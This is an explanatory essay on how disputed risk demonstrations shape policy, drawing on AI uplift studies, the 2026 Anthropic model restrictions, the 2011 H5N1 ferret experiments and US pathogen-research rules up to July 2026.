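# What happens to AI policy when a landmark risk demonstration is disputed

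## What a risk demonstration is and how it can be disputed

A risk demonstration is an experiment, test or documented incident that someone offers as evidence that a technology can cause serious harm. Examples include the bird flu experiments of 2011, in which researchers made a dangerous virus spread more easily between mammals, and a company's report that its new AI model can find security holes in software. Governments rely on such evidence because they want to act before the harm happens, when they often have little other evidence.

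Officials can respond to a striking result within days, but checking it takes months or years. In the second week of April 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched its Mythos model but kept it from broad release out of concern that it could expose unknown weaknesses in software, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). On Tuesday of that week, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met with the heads of Wall Street banks to discuss the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

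The largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory biology took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. Four new frontier models came out during its eight-week laboratory phase.

### The basic terms

Most of the technologies in these disputes are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) adopts the World Health Organization's wording, "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm". US policy has a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) quotes its definition, which covers life-science work that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public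 health and safety. In the broad sense, nearly all of biology and programming is dual-use, so showing that a tool has a harmful use establishes very little, and the harder question is how much the tool adds.

That quantity is uplift: how much better people do a task with a tool than with the best resources they would otherwise have. Take someone with a sudden bad headache who must decide whether to rest or call an ambulance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, put scenarios of this kind to 1,298 adults in the UK. Some had a chatbot to consult. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those same chatbots managed it in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the people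 without them, and they were no better at choosing what to do. So the uplift was nil or negative, even though the chatbots alone almost always named a relevant condition and chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. (The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all long superseded, and the result is no guide to what current chatbots do for patients.)

An uplift study measures uplift by comparing people who have the tool with a control group who do not, and in AI studies researchers usually limit the control group to the ordinary internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of "uplift": the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version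 over another, which does not involve human performance. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, calls the name "uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

A study that finds no statistically significant difference has a null result, which is not proof that there is no difference. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly split 153 novices into a group with chatbots and the internet and a group with the internet only. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the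 data are consistent with chatbots cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. So few people finished that the trial had low statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real). The headline comparison is therefore too imprecise to support the claim that chatbots do not help.

Replication repeats a study with new data, while reanalysis examines the original data again, though the two often go by the same name. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) cautions that one failed replication does not conclusively refute a finding, and one successful replication does not guarantee it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises large checks of both kinds in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of published claims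 held up with new data, and the effects were typically less than half their original size. When other analysts reworked the original data with their own defensible methods, 74% reached the same qualitative conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. This difference matters for policy because the case for a costly restriction often depends on the size of the effect.

### Five kinds of dispute

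People who call a risk demonstration "disputed" can mean different things. The simplest is that the reported facts are wrong. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's business school, attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) to attackers using AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, replied that the paper described almost every major one as an AI user without evidence and counted malware that had not existed for years. The school took the paper down later in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), and Siegel said a revision was under way.

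A study can report correct facts and still measure its subject poorly. In June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the gap to compare the same programmers with and without the model. The share of their code changes that entered a project within a week differed by only 1.4 percentage points, a null result. But in a sample of 2,019 of those changes, the programmers had accepted 95% themselves, and more than nine in ten changes were already entering projects before the model's release. That left little room for a better model to raise the share. Hua measured usefulness rather than danger, but a study of danger can just as easily choose an outcome that barely responds to differences between models.

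Critics can also argue that people could do the same thing without the technology. In a 2023 exercise, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and the researchers concluded that the chatbots would widen access to dangerous agents. Peppin and colleagues object that the exercise included no comparison with what the students could have found online. They use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a technology adds beyond existing tools. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* makes the same kind of objection to the evidence behind the recall, arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws. The appropriate comparison also changes as AI spreads into search engines and office software. Fewer people go without AI, so a control group that was realistic in one year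 may not be in the next.

A fourth objection is that the test result, even if accurate, does not carry over to the real world. METR notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet a few months later novices with frontier chatbots were no more likely to complete the core laboratory work than novices without them. One likely reason is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. It matters much more in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials, than in silico, where all the work happens on a computer. A test can also understate the risk. METR points out that 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to a chatbot, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes, and a determined user with months to practise could do better than they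 did. Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals as stand-ins, as Paskov and colleagues found. These stand-ins have different motives and constraints.

The last kind of dispute is about who made the claim. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that after the Fable 5 recall, Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the "ridiculous fear mongering" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The ransomware paper was open to similar suspicion because two of its four authors worked for a security vendor. A motive is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it cannot show that the claim is false. Beaumont's rebuttal was strong because it identified factual errors, which would have mattered just as much in a paper with no vendor involved.

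### Why settling one leaves the others open

Each of these objections needs its own kind of evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes this point in terms of validity, stating that strength in one part of a study does not make up for weakness in another, and that a well-established effect on a badly chosen outcome is "a credible answer to the wrong question".

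If an auditor had confirmed that four in five ransomware attackers used AI, the meaning of that figure would still depend on what counted as use. A gang that has a chatbot correct the grammar of a ransom note is using AI differently from one that has it write the attack. Even with a good definition, the figure would not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

A clean negative result has similar limits. Researchers can use a control group to answer the question about alternatives only for the tasks they chose and the resources they allowed. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out the routes nobody studied. "Confirmed" and "debunked" are therefore seldom the right words for a risk demonstration as a whole. They may be right about one of the five questions, so it helps to ask which one is meant.

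### Why the disputes last

Other people often cannot repeat a risk demonstration, which makes disputes about it harder to settle. The first obstacle is secrecy, some of which is well justified because a full account of a dangerous method would itself be dangerous. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Published results can also lack detail. One interviewee said that the documents companies release alongside new models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Governments withhold details too. According to Anthropic, the letter that led to the Fable 5 recall gave no details of the security concern. Without such information, critics have nothing to reanalyse and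 must decide whom to trust.

The models being studied also keep changing. A new Claude model came out during data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), and the researchers gave it to participants halfway through. Only 11% used it, with no significant effect on the results. Sometimes a model changes without notice. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues described one that began refusing far more requests partway through a project, with the earlier version no longer available. Researchers can rerun a written test on next month's model in an afternoon, but for an uplift study they have to recruit new people. By the time a careful check appears, the model it tested may well be obsolete, and defenders of the original claim can make that objection.

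Finally, the party that reports a danger often sells the product. AI companies see their models first and run many of the tests, so they are well placed to give warning. But warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and outsiders have trouble telling the warning from the advertising when the reporting is incomplete. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model in a biological test, but Peppin and colleagues note that it did not fully report its methods or whether the difference was statistically significant. Interviews have not filled the gap either. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts, but only one worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to reach more.

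### Overreaction, backlash and the problem of attribution

Governments therefore act while much of this is unresolved, and two charges tend to follow. One is overreaction, meaning a restriction whose burden is out of proportion to what the evidence supported when officials adopted it. Later discoveries that undermine or support the restriction do not change whether it was an overreaction. Anthropic made this charge about the recall, arguing that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument deserves an answer on its merits, even though the company bore the burden of the recall.

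Backlash is a loss of support for later measures because an earlier warning or restriction was discredited. It is the harder charge to prove because it requires showing why support fell. Support for a policy can fall for many reasons, and opponents may cite the failure of an old warning only because it is convenient.

The same difficulty arises whenever officials drop a rule, since they may have done so because the evidence weakened or because the government changed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the Commerce Department very large models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological risk. In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration revoked the order, which ended the reporting rule, as Pannu and colleagues record.

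The change of government is a likelier explanation for the revocation than the doubts about the evidence, although the doubts came first. The stated reason in Trump's replacement order was that the old order was an obstacle to American leadership in AI, according to Just Security, and the revocation covered the whole order, not just its biological provisions. The doubts may still have made the rule easier to abandon, but showing that would take evidence from the decision itself, such as officials citing the research.

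Cases are easier to interpret when the government stays the same. According to Just Security, the administration that stripped away oversight in January 2025 was seeking far more drastic controls by June 2026, after Mythos. A change of party cannot explain that shift. New evidence of the models' capabilities probably explains part of it, but the same article describes a widespread suspicion that senior officials were favouring certain companies for personal and political reasons.

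## The 2011 bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has devastated poultry flocks across Asia and occasionally infects people, probably through direct contact with birds. By February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 586 human cases and 346 deaths, according to KFF's news summary *Two New Analyses Raise Questions About Fatality Rate Of Bird Flu*. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and until 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Two research groups with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed that it could. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Their work was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as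 easier spread. Both groups used ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research.

Kawaoka's virus was less worrying than Fouchier's. Fouchier's group modified H5N1 itself. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and the flu virus behind the relatively mild 2009 pandemic, and it killed no ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012). Fouchier had been describing his results since September 2011, while Kawaoka said nothing in public until late January 2012, so most of what people had heard by then was about Fouchier's virus.

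### Early descriptions and later data

Fouchier first presented the work at a flu conference in Malta. The conference newspaper quoted him as saying, "This virus is airborne and as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus." *New Scientist* reported that the virus had spread to ferrets in separate cages and killed them. In November Fouchier told *Science* that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Days later Erasmus put up a web page that opened with the claim that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", although nobody had tested the new virus on humans. In January ABC News visited the laboratory and reported that all 40 exposed ferrets had died.

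In *Science versus Spin*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2012) traced these statements and found no sign that Fouchier or Erasmus had corrected the press reports at the time.

On 29 February 2012, Fouchier showed some of the data at a public meeting in Washington. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reported that the virus had passed from four infected ferrets to three of the four in a neighbouring cage, and to both exposed ferrets in a follow-up. The ferrets that caught it through the air carried much less virus than ferrets with seasonal flu, and none became severely ill. Fouchier now concluded that the virus did not yet spread like a pandemic or seasonal strain. Of eight ferrets that received it through the nose, one developed severe disease and none died. The only deaths he described were among six animals given very high doses directly into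 their lungs.

Fouchier blamed the press for the confusion. He told an interviewer in March that both the Malta talk and the original manuscript had made clear that ferrets infected through the air got sick but did not die. Michael Imperiale, a member of the US biosecurity board who had read that manuscript, remembered it differently: "We were led to believe by the paper that aerosol transmission is also lethal." Sandman found nobody who had come away from the talk or the original manuscript with the milder impression. No recording of the talk exists, and the original manuscript has stayed confidential, so outsiders cannot check who is right. Sandman is a harsh critic of Fouchier and admits to inferring his motives, but the public quotations do conflict.

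The dispute was therefore partly about whether the reported facts were wrong. Unusually, the scientist who had raised the alarm was the one who corrected them. His February account matches the paper that *Science* eventually printed: Medical Xpress (2012) reported that no ferret in either study died of an airborne infection.

### The advice to withhold details

The two manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff in 2011. The staff's concerns went to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, according to *H5N1* (2014) by Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge and board member. The board, a committee of outside experts, advises the government on research that people could misuse. It had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research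 Using Pathogens*.

The board's advice became public on 20 December 2011. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board was unanimous, and it had never before advised against publishing a paper in full. The department agreed and passed on the advice, which was not binding. Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other scientists objected, but the two researchers and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, accepted the advice.

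The second half of the proposal, which drew less attention, was for the government to set up a secure way to give the missing details to flu researchers and health officials with a legitimate need for them. No such system existed. If nobody could build one, publishing a redacted paper would keep the details from the people the board wanted to have them.

While the government was working on this, Fouchier and 38 other flu scientists declared a voluntary moratorium on experiments with such viruses on 20 January 2012. It was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

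The WHO brought 22 experts together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), the group agreed unanimously that a system for sharing redacted details could not be ready quickly. It agreed to extend the moratorium without setting an end date, and it favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Two participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the experiments.

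The group was not neutral. Fouchier and Kawaoka were both members, most of the others were flu researchers, and editors from the two journals attended. Sandman pointed out at the time that the WHO also wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share virus samples. None of this makes the practical objection to redaction wrong, and the two people who opposed full publication also accepted that objection.

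### The second review and publication

Fauci and others at the Geneva meeting recommended that the researchers revise their manuscripts and send them back to the board. The board met on 29 and 30 March, heard from both researchers and received a classified security briefing. This time it agreed unanimously that *Nature* should publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

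NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both camps' reasoning. The majority judged that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding information useful to public health, which could damage cooperation against flu.

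The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to do harm. To them, his viruses appeared as harmful as the strain they came from. They doubted that the data would help soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu in real time, and changes selected in a laboratory might not be the ones to look for in nature. Even after Fouchier's clarifications, members who had read the same manuscript and questioned him still disagreed about how dangerous the virus was.

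The US government accepted the board's new advice in April. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, added that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. Before the board's second meeting, Dutch officials had invoked European export-control law, which can require a licence to send sensitive technical information abroad. This gave the Dutch government a say over a paper that the United States had funded and an American journal wanted to print. It also added to the secrecy around the manuscripts, and Ehrlich blames that secrecy for many of the leaks and mistaken reports.

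*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June. The Dutch review may explain part of the seven-week gap, but the board had also asked for further changes to Fouchier's paper.

### How dangerous the virus was

Fouchier's data made the early press reports untenable, but they were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. He counted seven ferrets in all that had caught the virus through the air, none of them severely ill. With no deaths among seven animals, a standard 95% confidence interval for the death rate still runs from zero to about 41%. The evidence for the claims about spread was similarly weak. Fouchier said that the experiments could not show how efficiently the virus spread, which also undercuts his original comparison with seasonal flu.

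Several board members thought lethality was irrelevant. Cohen reported that *Science* contacted seven members after the February meeting, and all seven said that, at first glance, the new account had not changed their views. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, one of the seven, worried that a virus able to spread between mammals existed at all, because it could mix with other strains and "we have no idea what will come out." Flu viruses often become more or less deadly as they adapt to a new host, so a mild result in the first few ferrets would not have reassured him much.

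Scientists also disagreed about how well ferret experiments predict illness in people. Fouchier argued that earlier bouts of seasonal flu would give most people some protection, because ferrets with such a history did not become severely ill from ordinary H5N1. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, another board member, replied that there was "absolutely no data" for this beyond the animal model. More recently, NIH described an experiment in which H5N1 taken from a person who had not become severely ill killed every directly infected ferret within six days. One patient is not enough to conclude that H5N1 is always more severe in ferrets than in people.

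Part of the dispute was over the human death rate. The WHO's figures gave a rate of 59% (346 deaths among 586 cases), but they covered only confirmed cases, and people with mild illness seldom get tested. A group led by the virologist Peter Palese argued that the WHO was missing a very large number of infections. The group pooled surveys that had tested people's blood for signs of past infection. By its own criteria, 1.9% of those tested had been infected (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 3.4%). The group wrote that if 1% to 2% of everyone exposed had caught the virus, there had probably been millions of infections worldwide.

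With only a million infections, 346 deaths would be a rate of about 0.03%. That calculation assumes that health workers missed mild cases but no deaths, which is unlikely in places with little testing. The group itself said that the available data could not give an accurate death rate.

Osterholm's figure for missed infections was much lower, at 0.469%, according to *Debate on H5N1 death rate and missed cases continues* in CIDRAP News, which belongs to the research centre he directed. The rate depended heavily on which outbreaks the analyst counted. Among poultry workers, Palese's group found a rate of 3.2% around the 1997 outbreaks in Hong Kong, but 0.5%, close to Osterholm's figure, when it left those studies out. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records that Osterholm and a colleague put the death rate at 30% to 80%.

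Later estimates fall between the two sides' figures. A December 2025 review, *Estimates of epidemiological parameters for H5N1 influenza in humans*, cites a death rate of 53.5% among recorded cases from 1997 to 2015. One study it covers, which also tried to count undiagnosed infections, put the death rate at 14% of all infections in the 1997 Hong Kong outbreak and 33% in a 2006 outbreak in Turkey, with wide uncertainty around both. For comparison, the review gives a rate of 2% to 3% of cases for the 1918 pandemic. In the United States, one of the 70 people with a recorded outcome had died by March 2025, or about 1.4%, which shows how much the rate can vary between outbreaks. Palese was probably right that 59% overstated the risk to an infected person, but the Hong Kong and Turkey estimates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.03% that a million infections would imply. None of these figures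 measures the danger of the viruses made in 2011, which no human is known to have caught.

Sandman complained that scientists chose their technical opinions to suit their side. People who wanted the papers published tended to say that ferrets were a poor model and that many mild human cases had gone uncounted, while opponents tended to say that ferrets were a good model and that few cases had been missed. The two questions are unrelated, so honest experts should have given more mixed answers. At least one expert, the microbiologist Robert Krug, did so. He supported full publication but told Scientific American that the death rate, though surely below 60%, was "still too high for the world to tolerate" in a virus that spreads between people.

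### Why the board changed its advice

A sympathetic account of the reversal is that the board overreacted in December and corrected itself when it learned more. The majority's written findings support this, as does Imperiale's statement that the first manuscript had implied a deadlier virus. The board also heard unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, which made the papers look more useful for surveillance. Kawaoka also attributed the reversal to a better understanding of the work's public-health value, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

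But new facts about lethality cannot fully explain the board's change of position. Fauci told Cohen that the revisions were "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about clarifying the old data. In December the board had also wanted to redact Kawaoka's paper, although his virus had killed no ferrets. By March every member wanted that paper published in full, even though there had been no comparable correction about his virus's lethality.

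Osterholm said the board reached its decision because officials had steered it. In a letter to NIH that leaked in April 2012, he wrote that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports his complaints that the experts who spoke about how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves, and that nobody working directly on H5N1 control tested the claim that the data would improve surveillance. He called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. He also reported that Fouchier already had another result of the same kind, and argued that the board had only postponed the problem until the next manuscript. Osterholm said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. Ehrlich, who had also voted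 against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the letter made "very valid points".

NIH rejected the charge point by point in a letter described in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Amy Patterson, the official responsible, replied that members had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that her staff could find no comments from Osterholm. He had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. Officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had covered surveillance and control, and many members had told her that the security briefing was helpful.

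Patterson's reply weakens the claim that officials rigged the meeting, but a fair agenda would not remove the conflict of interest. Fauci's institute had paid for both studies, and he took part in the board's discussion as a non-voting member. Ehrlich later proposed an independent commission that would limit a funding agency's part in discussing research it had paid for. Still, pressure from officials is a poor explanation for the vote on Kawaoka's paper, since Osterholm, who complained loudest about the meeting, voted to publish it.

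The board member Ken Berns gave a plainer reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". Berns said there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. His explanation fits the rest of the evidence better than either of the other accounts alone. It explains why the advice changed for both papers, and it matches what the WHO's experts had agreed unanimously in February. The board had chosen redaction as a middle course in December, but by March this was no longer possible, and members had to choose between publishing the details and withholding them from everyone. All of them found the choice easy for Kawaoka's hybrid. The clarifications about lethality probably did matter for Fouchier's virus, because they gave the 12 members in the majority a reason to think that full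 publication was safe enough.

Berns's account also makes the board's December request look less like an overreaction. The board had some grounds for alarm, given what Fouchier had been saying and what at least one member took the manuscript to mean, and the restriction it asked for was voluntary and covered only parts of two papers. Its advice was weaker in practice, because it relied on a sharing system that nobody had designed. The majority who voted for publication seem to have agreed, since they urged the government to set up controlled access to sensitive findings because they expected more papers like these.

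### The policy that survived

On 29 March, the first day of the board's second meeting, the US government released its first policy on dual-use research of concern. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the policy required federal agencies to routinely review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1.

The experiments very probably brought about this policy. The board had proposed a framework for overseeing such research in 2007, and according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. That December, the government announced that it was developing a policy in the same statement that carried the board's advice on the two papers. It released the policy 14 weeks later. The board linked the policy to the urgency of its deliberations on H5N1.

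Fouchier's revised account did not undo the policy. It rested on the finding that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, which nobody seriously disputed, and it applied whether or not the ferrets had died. It was meant to catch risky projects early, when officials could still change an experiment instead of arguing over a finished manuscript. Ehrlich thought officials should have caught the bird flu studies at that stage, since they clearly fell within categories of experiment that expert reports had singled out for scrutiny in 2004 and 2007. She still considered US oversight inadequate in 2014, the year the government went further and paused funding for some research of this kind.

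## US rules on dangerous pathogen research, 2014 to 2026

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

Several accidents in US government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, and one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. In October the government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments on flu and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

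None of the accidents happened during a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to trust that even well-run laboratories would never let a pathogen escape. The ferret studies of 2011 had already shown how bad an escape might be. The accidents probably explain when the pause began, while its scope probably reflected the ferret studies.

The pause lasted three years. NSABB, the biosecurity board that had reviewed the bird flu papers, concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The Obama administration published guidance for a new review system in January 2017, days before it left office. The Trump administration adopted a version of that system in December and lifted the pause, so a change of party cannot explain the decision. Francis Collins, who ran NIH under both presidents, said the research helped the country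 prepare for rapidly evolving pathogens.

Under the 2017 framework, a group of specialists in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed proposals that might create or strengthen a potential pandemic pathogen. A pathogen qualified if it was likely both to spread widely among people and to make them severely ill. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer, and only a handful reached the group.

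### The Boston University experiment

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper on why the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus caused milder illness than the original strain. They had made a hybrid of the two and infected mice with it, and 80% of the mice died. Many news reports led with that figure, and some described a new Covid strain with an 80% death rate.

The 80% figure was correct, but it meant little without the results for the two parent viruses. Omicron killed none of the mice and the original strain killed all of them, so the hybrid was deadlier than Omicron and, if anything, less deadly than the original strain. The researchers had also used mice bred to be highly susceptible to the virus. The original strain killed only around 1% of the people it infected, so the hybrid's death rate in these mice could not be a forecast for humans.

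The death rate in mice with no previous infections could not prove that the hybrid was harmless to people. Omicron was good at evading existing immunity, and a virus that combined this with more severe illness might have been worse for people than either parent.

Officials were more concerned about procedure. Emily Erbelding of the NIH institute that funds infectious-disease research told the health news site STAT that the team had not made its plans for the experiment clear in its grant applications or progress reports, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss them first. NIH began examining whether the 2017 framework applied. The university replied that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, that the experiment had made the original virus less dangerous, and that it had no duty to notify NIH because NIH had not directly paid for the experiment.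 Putting the 80% death rate in context could not resolve this disagreement, because officials had to decide whether the experiment needed review before anyone knew how many mice would die.

The biosecurity board was already working on stricter rules to replace the framework when the episode gave the framework's critics a vivid example. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter rules since the bird flu experiments, had sent the board comments in September, the month before the paper appeared, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022) in The New York Times.

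### The unresolved origin of Covid-19

The argument over where the pandemic came from had a larger influence on the rules. Scientists who favour a natural origin point out that many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. Samples from the market contained the virus and genetic traces of animals that can catch it. The first SARS virus reached people through the wildlife trade, and nobody has shown that a laboratory held the Covid-19 virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

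Those who favour a laboratory origin note that the outbreak began in a city with a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, far from the bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives. Nobody has found an animal that was infected before the first human cases. China has also withheld records that could help rule an accident in or out. Some proponents think scientists engineered the virus, while others think a natural virus infected someone who was collecting or studying it.

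US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident or spread naturally from animals, most of them with low confidence. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the WHO said it could not rule out either explanation without data that China had not shared.

American officials changed the rules before the origin of Covid-19 was settled. The Biden administration's 2024 policy was a response to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that had altered bat viruses, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19, which is evidence against those experiments as its source but not against other work in the city. The studies still raised the question of how closely the United States was watching risky research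 that it paid for abroad, which mattered whatever had caused the pandemic.

Some of the lessons officials drew from Covid-19 do not depend on its origin. Zimmer and Mueller reported that the board's draft proposed also reviewing work on pathogens with low death rates, because Covid-19 had killed a small share of those infected and still devastated the world. The origin matters more to the balance between the risks of such research and the drawbacks of restricting it. If a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, research of this kind has already done enormous harm. If the virus came from animals, the accident risk is still real, but the drawbacks of restrictions that slow the study of animal viruses look greater.

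### The 2024 policy and the May 2025 order

The Biden White House released its policy on 6 May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. The policy combined the rules for dual-use research with those for potential pandemic pathogens. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and types of experiment that needed review, and warned of substantial new burdens. But Science reported that the final rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, calling it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects it approved.

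The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and calling for a replacement policy. On 7 May, NIH announced in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* that it had withdrawn its instructions for carrying out the 2024 rules and stopped accepting applications for such research.

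The government had changed, and so had its view of the evidence about Covid-19's origin. In April 2025 the White House had replaced the federal Covid-19 website with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the pandemic's true origin. The evidence itself had not become decisive, and one day was too short to learn that the 2024 policy did not work. The change of government therefore best explains the order's timing and severity. It explains less of the general direction, since the Biden administration had also been tightening the rules, partly because of the same concern about Wuhan.

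Presidents could replace these rules so easily because they were executive policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, except in part for the possession, use and transfer of certain listed agents. Most privately funded research falls outside the rules.

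In June 2025 NIH told the researchers it funds to check their projects for work the order might cover, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. It then paused 40 projects that year. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Science news report. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Officials had flagged 12 of them under the part of the order on resistance to treatment. An NIH letter to the White House listed another 172 awards, on all subjects, for possible suspension.

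These pauses are the strongest evidence of overreaction in the sequence. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not generally expect it to cause the kind of sudden outbreak that prompted the order. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is serious, and a laboratory strain could infect the people working with it, but that is a reason for careful containment and not obviously for stopping the research. Other paused projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

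### What the July 2026 policy bans

The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, so it was due in early September 2025. *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and came out on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier oversight system, including the 2012 rules that followed the bird flu experiments.

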